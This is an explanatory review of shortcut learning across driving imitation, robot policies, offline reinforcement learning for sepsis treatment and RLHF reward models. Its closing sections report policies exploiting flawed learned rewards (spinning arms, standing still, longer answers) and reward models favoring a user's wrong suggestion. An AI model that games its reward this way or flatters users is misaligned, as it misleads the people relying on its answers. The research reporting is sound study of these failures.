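In *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*, Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022) tested for copying by replacing all the past frames with copies of the current one at moments when the car was moving and the policy was about to keep going. This made the car seem to be standing still without changing the current view of the road. An ordinary cloned policy stopped in 40.88% of these cases, although nothing in the scene required it.

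The researchers then divided the network in two. One part reads the past frames and learns to predict only the change in action, aₜ − aₜ₋₁, so retaining the last action itself would do little to improve its predictions. The other part chooses the action from the current frame and a summary from the first part. This policy stopped in 16.18% of the cases. The table shows how many of 100 CARLA episodes each policy completed in dense traffic, averaged over three training runs.

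| Policy | Episodes completed |
|---|---|
| Current frame only | 13.1 |
| Current and past frames | 34.1 |
| Current and past frames, with Wen and colleagues' remedy | 31.2 |
| Current and past frames, with the divided network | 52.0 |

The past frames misled the policy, but they also helped it, because the researchers had withheld the car's speed and a single frame does not show motion. Simply removing the history would have made the policy worse, although the results from Grand Theft Auto might suggest doing so.

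Wen and colleagues add an adversary, a second network trained to predict the previous action from the policy's internal summary. Training penalizes the policy when the adversary succeeds. The adversary also receives the current action, so the policy isn't penalized for keeping information that both actions share. The method improved results in their robot tasks, where the inputs were short lists of numbers, but Chuang and colleagues found that it worked poorly with camera images.

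### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An open-loop test compares a policy's predictions with a recording, which continues the same way whatever the policy predicts. In a closed-loop test, the policy's actions determine what it sees next, so a car that wrongly stops must then act from a standstill. Closed-loop tests can therefore expose the copying that open-loop tests reward.

Even a closed-loop test may be too easy if the right route can be predicted from the car's past motion. Zhou, Shi and Li (2025), in *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, built a benchmark that breaks this link, using real traffic recordings from the Waymo Open Dataset. Each scenario keeps the same one second of history but adds new destinations, found by searching the lane map for combinations of turns, lane changes and driving straight ahead. A car that went straight through an intersection in the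 recording may now have to turn left, so extending its past path cannot reach both destinations.

Zhou and colleagues' baseline combines imitation with reinforcement learning. A network trained on recorded traffic summarizes the scene, and soft actor-critic learns to drive from this summary and the car's position, speed and destination. The reward favors progress and reaching the destination, and penalizes collisions, leaving the road and jerky control. The policy can therefore practice a left turn that no driver in the recording made. They report that it was safer and more adaptable than imitation alone. The traffic data are real, but the driving took place in a simulator, and someone still had to write a reward that captures good driving.

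### Causal confusion or feedback

In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) reject the causal explanation and attribute these failures to feedback, in which a policy's actions change its later inputs. A small mistake takes the policy into a situation the expert rarely demonstrated, where it is more likely to make another.

Suppose a policy disagrees with the expert on a fraction ε of the steps in an episode of T steps. Without feedback, it would make about Tε mistakes on average. With feedback, one mistake can spoil every later step, so the worst case grows with T²ε. For ε = 0.001 and T = 1,000, Tε is one mistake and T²ε is 1,000.

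Spencer and colleagues object to the word "causal" on technical grounds. A confounder makes P(action | state) differ from P(action | do(state)). De Haan and colleagues name the previous state and action as the confounder, but Spencer and colleagues point out that the policies in those experiments could observe all the relevant variables. With unlimited data covering every situation, and a network able to represent the expert, cloning would recover the expert's policy. They therefore attribute the failure to limited data or an unsuitable network, but concede that an unobserved confounder would cause problems even with unlimited data.

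They also found that plain cloning did well on standard benchmarks. With 25 demonstrations, it scored 3,258 in Hopper, where the expert scored 3,554, and 4,605 in HalfCheetah (a two-legged running robot), where the expert scored 4,487. They repeated experiments in which others, including de Haan and colleagues, had reported poor results from cloning, and got reasonable results with better optimization and different networks. They concluded that the benchmarks were too easy to show the errors that build up in real driving.

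Spencer and colleagues distinguish three levels of difficulty:

- **Easy:** the network can represent the expert's policy, so more data is enough.
- **Intermediate:** the network cannot represent it exactly, but the expert sometimes visits every situation the learner will reach.
- **Hard:** the network cannot represent it, and the learner reaches situations the expert never showed, so the expert has to give further advice.

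For the intermediate level, they propose running the policy in a simulator and giving more weight to the expert's examples from situations the policy visits more often than the expert does. If the policy stands still in 30% of its steps and the expert in 10%, the expert's examples of standing still count three times as much. They prove that, under certain assumptions, this stops errors from compounding, but the standard benchmarks left almost no room to show an improvement.

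The two accounts lead to different predictions. If the policy relies on the wrong feature, it should fail as soon as someone breaks the link, even in a single decision, and more recordings with the link intact should not help. If feedback is the main problem, single decisions should be about as accurate as the held-out error suggests, and training on situations the policy itself reaches should prevent the failures.

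The frozen frames are evidence for the first account, because Chuang and colleagues examined single decisions, before errors could build up. They also tried DAgger, in which the expert labels situations that the policy reaches. DAgger raised the number of completed episodes from 34.1 to 42.7, as the feedback account predicts, but the divided network did better without new labels. The inertia problem grew in Codevilla and colleagues' experiments, but this does not show which account is right, because the extra hours lacked the variety that Spencer and colleagues' argument requires.

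Much of the disagreement seems to be about terminology. Spencer and colleagues accept that the learner learns to rely on features that predict the expert's actions well but change in deployment. That reliance explains why the car first fails to start, and feedback then keeps it from recovering. The expert's steady habits create the correlation between these features and the expert's actions, much as an agent's own routine creates one in policy confounding.

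### A correction that cancels the original

In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe a shortcut that more data cannot remove. They wanted to improve a large robot policy without retraining it. In their method, a person watches the robot and takes over when it is about to fail, and a small network learns a correction to add to the large policy's action. If the large policy proposes a_b and the person does a_h, the correct label for the small network's output Δ is a_h − a_b.

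It seems natural to show the small network the proposal it has to correct. But the error in the correction is then

Δ − (a_h − a_b) = (a_b + Δ) − a_h

The right side is the error of a policy that imitates the person directly. Guo and colleagues proved that learning the correction and learning the whole action are then the same problem. Suppose the large policy proposes moving 5 mm and the person moves 7 mm. The small network can estimate the 7 from the camera image and subtract the 5 it was given. If the large policy proposes 9 instead, the small network subtracts 9, so the proposal has no effect on what the robot does.

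This solution is exact, so more takeovers do not rule it out. It also reproduces what the person did, so the rule itself is not wrong. The problem is that a small network has to learn the entire skill from a few takeovers. That fits Spencer and colleagues' emphasis on limited data and unsuitable networks better than Guo and colleagues' label of "causal confusion".

To fix this, they withhold the proposal and give the small network only the size of the proposed movement. In a simulated task of placing a soft pad, the large policy succeeded 57.5% of the time on its own and 95.0% with the correction. When the small network also received the proposal, success fell to 40.0%, often because the gripper hovered over the target, making small back-and-forth movements.

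On a physical arm that inserted plugs into sockets, two hours of human takeovers raised success from 10.0% to 53.3%. Retraining the large policy on two hours of human corrections reached 20.0%. Each figure comes from only 30 attempts. The researchers did not run the physical arm with the version that sees the proposal, so the direct evidence for this shortcut comes from simulation.

### Camera angle instead of instruction

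General robot policies are supposed to carry out many tasks on request. Most are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. Their training data often combine recordings from many laboratories, each with its own cameras, rooms and tasks, so a policy can infer the task from the appearance of the scene without using the instruction.

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, showed this on a physical arm. They fine-tuned π₀, a widely used model of this kind, on one task filmed from viewpoint A and another from viewpoint B. When they gave it the second task's instruction with the camera at viewpoint A, it carried out the first task. With the viewpoints swapped, it succeeded only 20% of the time.

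They measured the link between viewpoint and task with normalized mutual information, which is 0 when the two are unrelated and 1 when each determines the other. For two equally large datasets that share no viewpoints and no tasks, it equals

4 / (D + 4)

where D is the sum of the entropies, in bits, of the viewpoints and tasks within each dataset. With one viewpoint and one task in each, D is 0 and the link is perfect. With four equally common viewpoints and four equally common tasks in each, every entropy is 2 bits, so D is 8 and the measure falls to 0.33.

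Overlap between the datasets weakens the link further. When the researchers added a third task filmed from both viewpoints, the arm stopped following the viewpoint and succeeded 75% of the time in the swapped tests. Generating artificial images of each scene from the other viewpoint raised success to 55%. But variety helps only if it is independent of the task. In simulation, increasing the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 without sharing any between tasks reduced success in the swapped tests to zero.

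Whether a policy takes the shortcut depends on the model as well as the data. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, trained several models on the same two simulated tasks with different viewpoints. SmolVLA showed no shortcut behavior, while the much larger π₀ and its successor π₀.₅ did. Replacing SmolVLA's pretrained vision-language network with others generally gave worse results, even when the replacement scored better on general benchmarks.

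The researchers could predict these failures from the first camera frame. They compared a model's internal representation of its action, h, with its average representations for the instructed task and for the task that matched the viewpoint:

m = (‖h − c_task‖ − ‖h − c_view‖) / ‖c_task − c_view‖

A positive m means the planned action is closer to the one suggested by the viewpoint. Across 21 combinations of model and viewpoint difference, m had a rank correlation of 0.83 with how often the robot attempted the wrong task. Feedback cannot explain this correlation, because the robot had not yet moved when m was measured.

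Gerigk and colleagues' remedy, task scrubbing, resembles Wen and colleagues' adversary. A classifier tries to identify the task from the visual features, and training changes those features to make this harder, so the instruction identifies the task more reliably than those features do. Gerigk and colleagues report that task scrubbing made policies more robust in simulation and on physical robots, and often eliminated the shortcut.

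Common benchmarks can hide the problem. According to *LangGap* (2026), they assign only one task to each arrangement of objects, so a policy can succeed without using the instruction. The paper cites an earlier finding that models made identical movements even when given meaningless text. Its own benchmark of 99 tasks uses several instructions for the same arrangement.

Changing only the instruction is not a sufficient test either. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) describes policies that use the instruction to retrieve a location memorized from the demonstrations. Such a policy responds correctly to a new instruction as long as every object is in its usual place, so a tester also has to move the objects.

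## Sepsis treatment policies learned from hospital records

Engineers can test a driving policy in a simulator before it goes on the road, but researchers can't let an untested policy choose drugs for patients. Medical policies therefore usually come from offline reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns from fixed records and never tries an action itself. The records limit both what the policy can learn and how well researchers can check it.

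The best-known example concerns sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Doctors give intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels, to keep a patient's blood pressure up. It is still uncertain how much of each to give and when. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented the AI Clinician, a system they trained to recommend doses. They reported that its choices had a reliably higher estimated value than those of human doctors.

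### 750 states and 25 treatments

The training records came from MIMIC-III, a database from a Boston teaching hospital, and covered 17,083 intensive care admissions with sepsis. The researchers selected 48 variables, including age, other illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results and treatments received. They took up to 72 hours of each stay, split it into four-hour steps, and averaged or summed the measurements within each step.

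A clustering algorithm then sorted these steps into 750 groups with similar measurements, and each group became a state. The researchers divided the doses of fluid and vasopressor into five levels each (no dose, plus four equally common ranges), which gives 25 possible treatments. The reward was 100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if the patient had died, with no intermediate rewards.

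By counting how often each treatment led from one state to another, they estimated the transition probabilities T. The value of treatment a in state s is then

Q(s, a) = Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) · [R(s′) + γ · V(s′)]

where R is the reward, γ is the discount factor (0.99) and V(s′) is the value of the best treatment in the next state. The policy recommends the treatment with the highest Q. The researchers excluded transitions that occurred fewer than five times, so that the policy would not recommend treatments doctors had hardly ever tried.

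Researchers built 500 models and kept the one whose policy scored best, by a cautious estimate, on held-out MIMIC-III patients. They tested this policy, called the AI Clinician, on a second database, eRI, using 79,073 admissions to 128 intensive care units across the United States. The estimated average return was 84.5 for the AI Clinician and 56.9 for the doctors. The AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave. The eRI patients received vasopressors 17% of the time and would have received them 30% of the time under its policy.

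In eRI, 16.4% of the patients died in the hospital. Without discounting, an average return of 84.5 would mean that only about 8% died, and with discounting the death rate would be even lower. If the estimate is right, the AI Clinician would have prevented at least half of the deaths, so the estimate's credibility depends heavily on how the researchers calculated it.

### Why a helpful drug can look harmful

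Sicker patients receive more treatment and die more often. If the records describe severity poorly, the treatment appears to cause the deaths, a problem called confounding by severity. Severity is then a hidden cause that links the action to the reward, whereas the hidden cause in the simulated driving tasks described earlier linked two parts of the scene.

Suppose 2,000 patients face a single decision about a drug that helps everyone, and severity is the only other thing that affects survival:

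| Patients | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately ill | 10 of 200 (5%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |
| Severely ill | 320 of 800 (40%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| All | 330 of 1,000 (33%) | 180 of 1,000 (18%) |

When the records include severity, giving the drug has a higher value than withholding it for both moderately ill patients (90 compared with 80) and severely ill patients (20 compared with 0), so the learned policy gives it to everyone. When the records omit severity, giving the drug has a value of 34 and withholding it has a value of 64, so the learned policy gives it to no one. If doctors followed this second policy, 30% of patients would die, compared with 22.5% under the first policy and 25.5% under current practice.

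A similar reversal appears in real records. *Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses conventional statistics to compare patients who received only norepinephrine, the standard first vasopressor, with patients whose doctors soon added epinephrine. In a newer version of the Boston database, 44.7% of the epinephrine group died, compared with 38.1% of the norepinephrine-only group. But the epinephrine group was sicker from the start. After adjustment for 24 recorded variables, epinephrine appeared to lower mortality by 9.7 percentage points, though the range of uncertainty extended from almost no effect to a reduction of 19 points.

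### What the designer leaves out

Omitting a variable can also make a treatment look better than it is. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?* (Lu, Shahn and colleagues, 2020) compares sepsis policies trained with and without each patient's cumulative past doses. Doctors tend to give less treatment to patients who have already had a lot, and these patients also tend to do worse. A policy trained without past doses therefore learns to associate less treatment with worse outcomes.

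Dropping the past doses multiplied the average recommended vasopressor dose by 1.6 to 1.8 and the fluid dose by 1.7 to 3.1. One policy recommended vasopressors at every step, whereas doctors gave none in 84% of steps. Lu and colleagues call this obviously harmful. They note that all three earlier sepsis studies using the same family of algorithms had left out treatment history.

Summarizing the data can also remove information. *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Jeter, Josef and colleagues, 2019) describes a patient whose blood pressure plummets and who recovers after receiving a vasopressor, all within four hours. A summary of those four hours may show a normal blood pressure and a vasopressor, so a policy could learn to give vasopressors to patients who do not need them. The AI Clinician's designers agree that four-hour intervals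 are coarse, and describe them as a compromise with the available data.

Even with the same variables, the way a designer groups patients affects the policy. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) sorted sepsis patients into 100 clusters and learned a policy, then repeated this four times with different random starting points for the clustering. The new policies recommended the same treatment as the first only 26% of the time. With 200 clusters, agreement fell to 14%. Lu and colleagues found that changing only the random seed made the share of steps without a vasopressor vary from 27% to 48%, although the policies' estimated values were similar.

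The available actions also affect how a policy treats patients. When Gottesman and colleagues let a policy decide only whether to put patients on a ventilator, it chose ventilation noticeably more often than doctors did. It had learned to recognize patients who needed more care, but ventilation was the only treatment it could choose. The overuse disappeared when fluids and vasopressors were also available.

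The missing information includes doctors' intentions. When doctors and families decide to let a patient die in comfort, doctors stop vasopressors even though the patient is getting worse. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) points out that the records do not label these decisions separately from ordinary treatment, and that a standard check of prediction error does not detect a policy that has learned from these decisions. In studies it cites, the share of intensive care deaths that follow withdrawal of life support ranges from 0% to 84%.

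The AI Clinician study tried to exclude patients whose treatment had been withdrawn. It removed those who had received vasopressors, were no longer receiving them when their data ended, and died within 24 hours. This rule is a guess based on what happened after the decision to withdraw treatment, so it would miss a patient who lived for two more days.

Researchers still choose different variables. *Stable CDE Autoencoders with Acuity Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps 33 of the original 48, while *Offline Deep Q\* Estimation with Diffusion Models* (2026) uses 41. The 46 inputs listed in *medR* (2026), published six years after Lu and colleagues' warning, include whether the patient is on a ventilator but not earlier doses of fluid or vasopressor.

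### Estimating a policy's value from other people's decisions

Off-policy evaluation uses records of one policy, here the doctors', to estimate how well another would do. The usual method is importance weighting, which gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembles what the new policy would have recommended. For a patient with states sₜ and treatments aₜ, the weight is

w = Πₜ π_new(aₜ | sₜ) / π_doctors(aₜ | sₜ)

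and the estimated value of the new policy is the average of w · R over all N patients, where R is a patient's return. The AI Clinician's designers used a variant that divides by the sum of the weights instead of N, which makes the estimate steadier but can bias it.

In the example above, the estimate for the policy that never gives the drug uses only untreated patients. If the records include severity, each untreated moderately ill patient has a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25 and each untreated severely ill patient has a weight of 1/0.2 = 5. The estimated number of deaths is 80 × 1.25 + 100 × 5 = 600 out of 2,000, or 30%, which is correct. If the records omit severity, half of all patients appear to go untreated at random, so each untreated patient has a weight of 2. The estimate is then 180 × 2 = 360 deaths, or 18%.

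The evaluation repeats the policy's mistake because it relies on the same incomplete description of the patients. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) advises readers to ask first whether the system had access to every variable that influenced the doctors' decisions. No statistical test can confirm that it did, so someone who knows the disease has to judge.

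### 25 patients out of 3,855

Even with complete records, the estimate may depend on very few patients. Suppose a policy recommends one treatment at each of 13 steps, and doctors choose it with probability 0.7 each time. They follow the policy throughout a stay with probability 0.7¹³, or about 1%. In a test set of 3,855 patients, about 37 would have been treated as the policy recommends at every step. If these patients had equal weights, one more death among them would raise the estimated mortality by almost three percentage points.

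In a 2018 paper, Gottesman and colleagues learned a policy from 750 clusters of MIMIC-III data and tested it on 3,855 patients. On average, only 25 of those patients had a weight above zero, and they had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 steps instead of 13. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common treatment for each state matched only 167 patients.

The AI Clinician was evaluated using a softened version of its policy, which took the recommended action 99% of the time and another action 1% of the time. This gives every patient some weight, but usually very little. If the 1% is spread evenly over the 24 other treatments, a single disagreement between the recommended treatment and the one given makes a patient's weight about 2,400 times smaller than agreement on an equally common treatment would.

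Jeter and colleagues noticed that in most of the 500 models in the original AI Clinician paper, a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors scored higher than the doctors' treatment. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied that the no-treatment score is based only on patients who received neither treatment, who are the healthiest. They argued that the AI Clinician's score was not raised in the same way, because the AI Clinician would then have recommended no treatment for most patients, but it recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave.

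This answers the charge that the AI Clinician had learned to do nothing. But it is also an admission that the method can rate a bad policy highly because of which patients it retains. The same method was used to select the final model and to calculate the figure of 84.5. The weights correct for severity only if the states describe severity well and the records include enough severely ill patients who went untreated.

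### The dose curve

The AI Clinician's designers also argued that, in eRI, mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones and rose as doses went further above or below them.

Gottesman and colleagues had drawn the same kind of plot for their own learned policy, a policy that chose doses at random, and one that never treated anyone. All three curves were U-shaped, and for vasopressors they were indistinguishable.

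The curve's shape comes from how doctors dose these treatments. Most doses are small and a few are very large, so three of the four nonzero dose levels are close to zero on the plot's scale. For most patients, the gap between the actual and the recommended dose is therefore close to the actual dose, whatever the policy recommends. Patients who receive large doses are sicker and die more often, so the curve mostly shows confounding by severity.

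Three of the AI Clinician's designers co-wrote the paper with this result, which appeared five months before the AI Clinician. In their 2019 reply, they mention another limitation of their plot, which counts a patient who received a liter too much fluid and later a liter too little as having received exactly the recommended amount.

### The patient with low blood pressure

Jeter and colleagues also tried to rebuild the AI Clinician. For one patient, their version recommended no treatment for much of a 15-hour period in which blood pressure was below the usual target. They blamed the evaluation method and the reward, which depended only on survival, not on restoring blood pressure.

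Komorowski and colleagues objected that Jeter and colleagues' system differed from theirs. It used one-hour steps and data from only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments, so the policy could learn little about when to start them. This patient's doctors had also tolerated very low blood pressure for more than 10 hours, which suggests circumstances that the data did not show. Komorowski and colleagues defended the reward because treatments that improve blood pressure or urine output in the short term can reduce long-term survival.

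The objection is fair, since one patient in a rebuilt system cannot show what the original would have done. But they explain the odd case by saying the records lacked something important, and that gap is also the main reason to doubt the policy.

They also reported that their model predicted a mortality of 22.47% when it simulated the doctors' own policy, and the actual figure was 22.5%. This is a weak test of how a new policy would perform. In the example with 2,000 patients, a model that leaves out severity predicts the current mortality of 25.5% exactly but is still wrong about what would happen if doctors stopped giving the drug.

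### Other hospitals and newer estimates

Testing the AI Clinician on eRI showed that its high score was not peculiar to one Boston hospital. But the test used the same variables and the same kind of estimate, so any omission common to both databases would have affected both results. Jeter and colleagues noticed that patients who received up to 1.2 liters less fluid than recommended had nearly twice the mortality in MIMIC-III, but no higher mortality in eRI. Komorowski and colleagues attributed this difference partly to noise, since the MIMIC-III test set had only 3,417 patients, and partly to real uncertainty about whether giving less fluid is harmful.

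Zhang and colleagues also got different results for epinephrine in two databases. They estimated a 9.7-point reduction in mortality in the first and a 0.7-point increase in the second, which covered many hospitals. The second estimate was based on only 568 patients and was uncertain by more than 25 points in each direction, so it neither confirms nor refutes the first.

Even with newer evaluation methods, a policy's estimated benefit can depend on the method used. *Learning from the Unseen* (2026) used MIMIC-III records to compare always giving fluid with never giving it, based on a severity score where lower is better. A standard method estimated 66.3 for always and 67.2 for never. A method that allows for actions missing from the records estimated 62.1 and 68.6 for the same patients, a much larger advantage for giving fluid.

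*EHR-MPC* (2026) reports that importance weighting is still unreliable for policies that differ from what doctors do, and that simulated patients are only as realistic as the model that generates them. It recommends checking whether the two methods give similar estimates. Similar estimates are some evidence against noise but weaker evidence against confounding, because a simulator fitted to records that omit severity would have the same bias as the importance weights. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) includes agreement with doctors among its measures, but a policy that copied the doctors would score perfectly on it.

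### Untested at the bedside

These studies discredit much of the evidence for the AI Clinician's advantage, but they do not show that its advice would harm patients, because no doctor in them chose a dose on a learned policy's recommendation. Komorowski and colleagues themselves wrote in 2019 that the system was "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device and needed prospective trials.

Randomized trials have tested a strategy similar to the AI Clinician's, which generally recommended more vasopressor and less fluid. Hamadtalla, Mohammed and colleagues (2026), in *Early Vasopressor Initiation Before Complete Fluid Resuscitation in Adults With Septic Shock*, reviewed two trials in which patients received vasopressors earlier and 1.1 to 2.1 liters less fluid in the first day. Neither trial found a benefit in its main outcome. The review's nine observational studies had conflicting results,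 probably in part because the sickest patients get vasopressors soonest. The trials applied one strategy to everyone, so they do not rule out a benefit from tailoring doses to each patient, but their results make it hard to believe that tailoring would halve mortality.

A later reinforcement learning study, OVISS, is closer to a direct test. It produced a rule for when to add vasopressin, another vasopressor. According to *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, following the rule typically means adding it at a norepinephrine dose of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute, whereas doctors waited until 0.37. Patients whose treatment happened to follow the rule died less often. *ABC’S of AI* urges caution because this benefit is larger than expected from randomized trials of such drugs, which together suggest a 5% relative reduction in deaths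 but are also compatible with a small increase.

A trial in 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho is now comparing two fixed thresholds, one early and one late, for adding vasopressin. Its plan, *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic*, assigns the threshold by hospital and period, so the choice does not depend on how sick a patient is. This removes the confounding in the records, but the trial does not test the learned rule.

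Hospitals have tested the AI Clinician only in preliminary studies. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* describes a "passive evaluation" in British intensive care units, in which the system's recommendations do not guide treatment. *AI Clinician XP2* describes a follow-up in which doctors would assess the system in real time, with 64 participants. The follow-up was observational and too small to measure an effect on deaths. Its registry entry, last updated in February 2023, lists its status as unknown.

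## Reward models that mistake a side effect for the goal

The AI Clinician's reward came straight from the records, based on whether a patient survived for 90 days. For many tasks, nobody can write down a reward like that. No formula measures how helpful an answer is, but people can usually say which of two answers they prefer. Engineers collect these preferences and use them to train a reward model, a network whose scores serve as the reward for training a policy. For language models, this procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

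If the reward model gives attempts A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the usual assumption is that people choose B with probability

P(B over A) = e^r(B) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(B) − r(A)))

Under the logistic formula that Brown and Young fitted to their agents' choices, B should win 73% of the time if it scores 1 point higher than A, and 95% of the time if it scores 3 points higher. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. An algorithm such as PPO then trains the policy to get high scores.

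When a policy is trained on a learned reward model's scores, whatever feature the reward model relies on becomes the policy's target. Training the policy can also make the reward model's mistakes worse, because it searches for the highest-scoring behavior, which may be unlike anything in the comparisons used to train the reward model.

### Calm water

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) calls this problem reward confusion and introduces six small grid tasks to study it. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and calms when the agent stays in one place. In runs where the agent goes straight to the goal and stops there, calm water predicts success.

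Suppose every run lasts 30 steps. One reward model gives a point for each step at the goal, and another gives a point for each step with calm water.

| Run | Points for being at the goal | Points for calm water |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal after 12 steps and stays | 18 | 18 |
| Wanders the whole time | 0 | 0 |
| Stands still from the start | 0 | 30 |

If the comparisons include only the first two kinds of run, both reward models predict every choice equally well. But a policy trained on the second model gets the highest reward by never moving. Chen and colleagues made such gaps in the data likely by limiting low-scoring runs to 10% of each dataset, because real records contain few failures when failures have serious consequences.

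Their remedy, IMPEC, chooses which runs to compare. It picks the run whose rank, once known, would most reduce the reward model's uncertainty, then collects comparisons until it finds that run's place in a sorted list. That place determines how the run compares with every other run on the list, so a list of 30 runs yields up to 435 comparisons. A run that stops in the wrong place should be a good candidate to rank, because the two reward models above score it differently.

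The table shows average returns over five training runs, with standard deviations. In the last three tasks, the misleading pattern held in 90% of training levels.

| Task | Misleading feature | Standard method | IMPEC | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | Calm water | 12.9 ± 8.2 | 18.1 ± 2.2 | 0.10 |
| Moving obstacles | Calm water | 7.2 ± 6.6 | 11.8 ± 2.8 | 0.09 |
| Lava | Calm water | 8.7 ± 12.8 | 17.7 ± 2.0 | 0.08 |
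| Lava, goal moves | Goal's usual position | 3.5 ± 1.3 | 7.2 ± 2.2 | 0.01 |
| Fetch a key | Yellow | 10.6 ± 2.9 | 11.5 ± 1.2 | 0.26 |
| Go to a door | Upper wall | 1.6 ± 0.3 | 1.7 ± 0.5 | 0.37 |

The standard method's results vary so much because some training runs learned the right reward and others learned the misleading one. The evidence for IMPEC is fairly weak outside the fourth task. In a separate test with 25 runs per method, 6 runs failed with the standard method and 2 with IMPEC (p = 0.08). Choosing informative comparisons without sorting the runs also produced 6 failures.

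With 1,500 comparisons, the standard method became as consistent as IMPEC. Chen and colleagues count this as ten times IMPEC's data, but IMPEC also used 150 comparisons for sorting, so the ratio is closer to five. Neither IMPEC nor more comparisons can help if no recorded run stops in the wrong place.

### Reaching, feeding and scratching

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found similar failures in three simulated robot tasks. They generated the comparisons from the true reward, which ruled out human error. They trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward. The middle columns show how often the policy trained on the learned reward succeeded, for different numbers of comparisons used to train the reward model.

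| Task | 780 | 7,140 | 52,326 | Policy trained on true reward | Reward model's test accuracy (52,326) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 4% | 5% | 10% | 83% | 96.6% |
| Feed a patient | 6% | 44% | 60% | 99% | 97.6% |
| Scratch an itch | 0% | 0.3% | 1% | 97% | 92.8% |

More comparisons helped substantially only in the feeding task. Even there, the policy failed 40% of the time, although the reward model ranked almost all test pairs correctly. The test pairs came from the same kinds of run as the training pairs, so they had the same gaps.

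In nearly all the recorded feeding runs, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to score the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and mouth, when it should have scored the distance between them. The two measures are equivalent until the spoon passes the mouth. Past that point, the signed difference kept increasing the reward, so the robot moved the spoon toward the back of the patient's head. In the data for the reaching task, higher speed was correlated with slightly higher reward, and the robot folded its arm and spun much faster than in any recorded run.

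Larger reward models did not reliably help. Results improved steadily with model size only on the feeding task with the largest dataset. In one comparison, a larger network was closer to the true reward than a smaller one on the recorded runs (a distance of 0.210 versus 0.233) but further from it in the situations the policy reached (0.707 versus 0.598).

Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, greatly improved reaching. It did not fix feeding, because the reward model needed the misleading input. Removing a relevant input also did harm. When the reward model had no information about the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded only 4% of the time. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without that information, so the reward model needed it even though the policy did not.

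### Longer answers

For language models, the best-measured side effect that reward models mistake for the goal is length. Thorough answers tend to be long, so people choose the longer of two answers slightly more often. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) studied three datasets in which the longer answer won 56%, 60% and 63% of comparisons. The reward models exaggerated this tendency, with correlations between length and score ranging from 0.55 to 0.72 among answers to the same question.

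The researchers then trained language models on these rewards with PPO. To find out how much of the gain came from length, they sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide (a token is a word or part of one) and compared scores before and after training within each bin:

gain at equal length = Σ_b (n_b / N) · (average score after − average score before, in bin b)

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total.

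| Dataset | Average length, before and after | Total gain | Gain at equal length | Share not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (general questions) | 100, 230 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% |
| Stack (technical questions) | 203, 257 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% |
| RLCD (conversations) | 59, 94 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% |

The 2% is uncertain because few WebGPT answers from before and after training were similar in length. When a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model kept the answers to 120 tokens on average, the share was 15%, so length still explained most of the gain.

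In a second test, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. Policies trained with this formula beat the starting model in 56%, 59% and 64% of comparisons, while policies trained with the learned rewards won 58%, 58% and 63%. The language models that judged the comparisons may favor length, but that cannot fully explain the results, because choosing the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48%, 57% and 52%.

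Length bias is probably much smaller in recent reward models. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, four of them near the top of a standard leaderboard. Among answers to the same prompt, the average correlation between length and score was only 0.10 in magnitude, though the prompts differed from those in the 2023 study. Several newer models had overcorrected, giving correct math solutions lower scores when a rewrite made them longer and sometimes ranking them below wrong ones.

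### Agreement, hedging and jargon

Other biases remain large. Fein and colleagues found that adding an expression of doubt to correct answers reduced the reward models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. They also added a wrong suggestion from the user to questions for which a reward model had scored the correct answer highest. The models then favored the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases.

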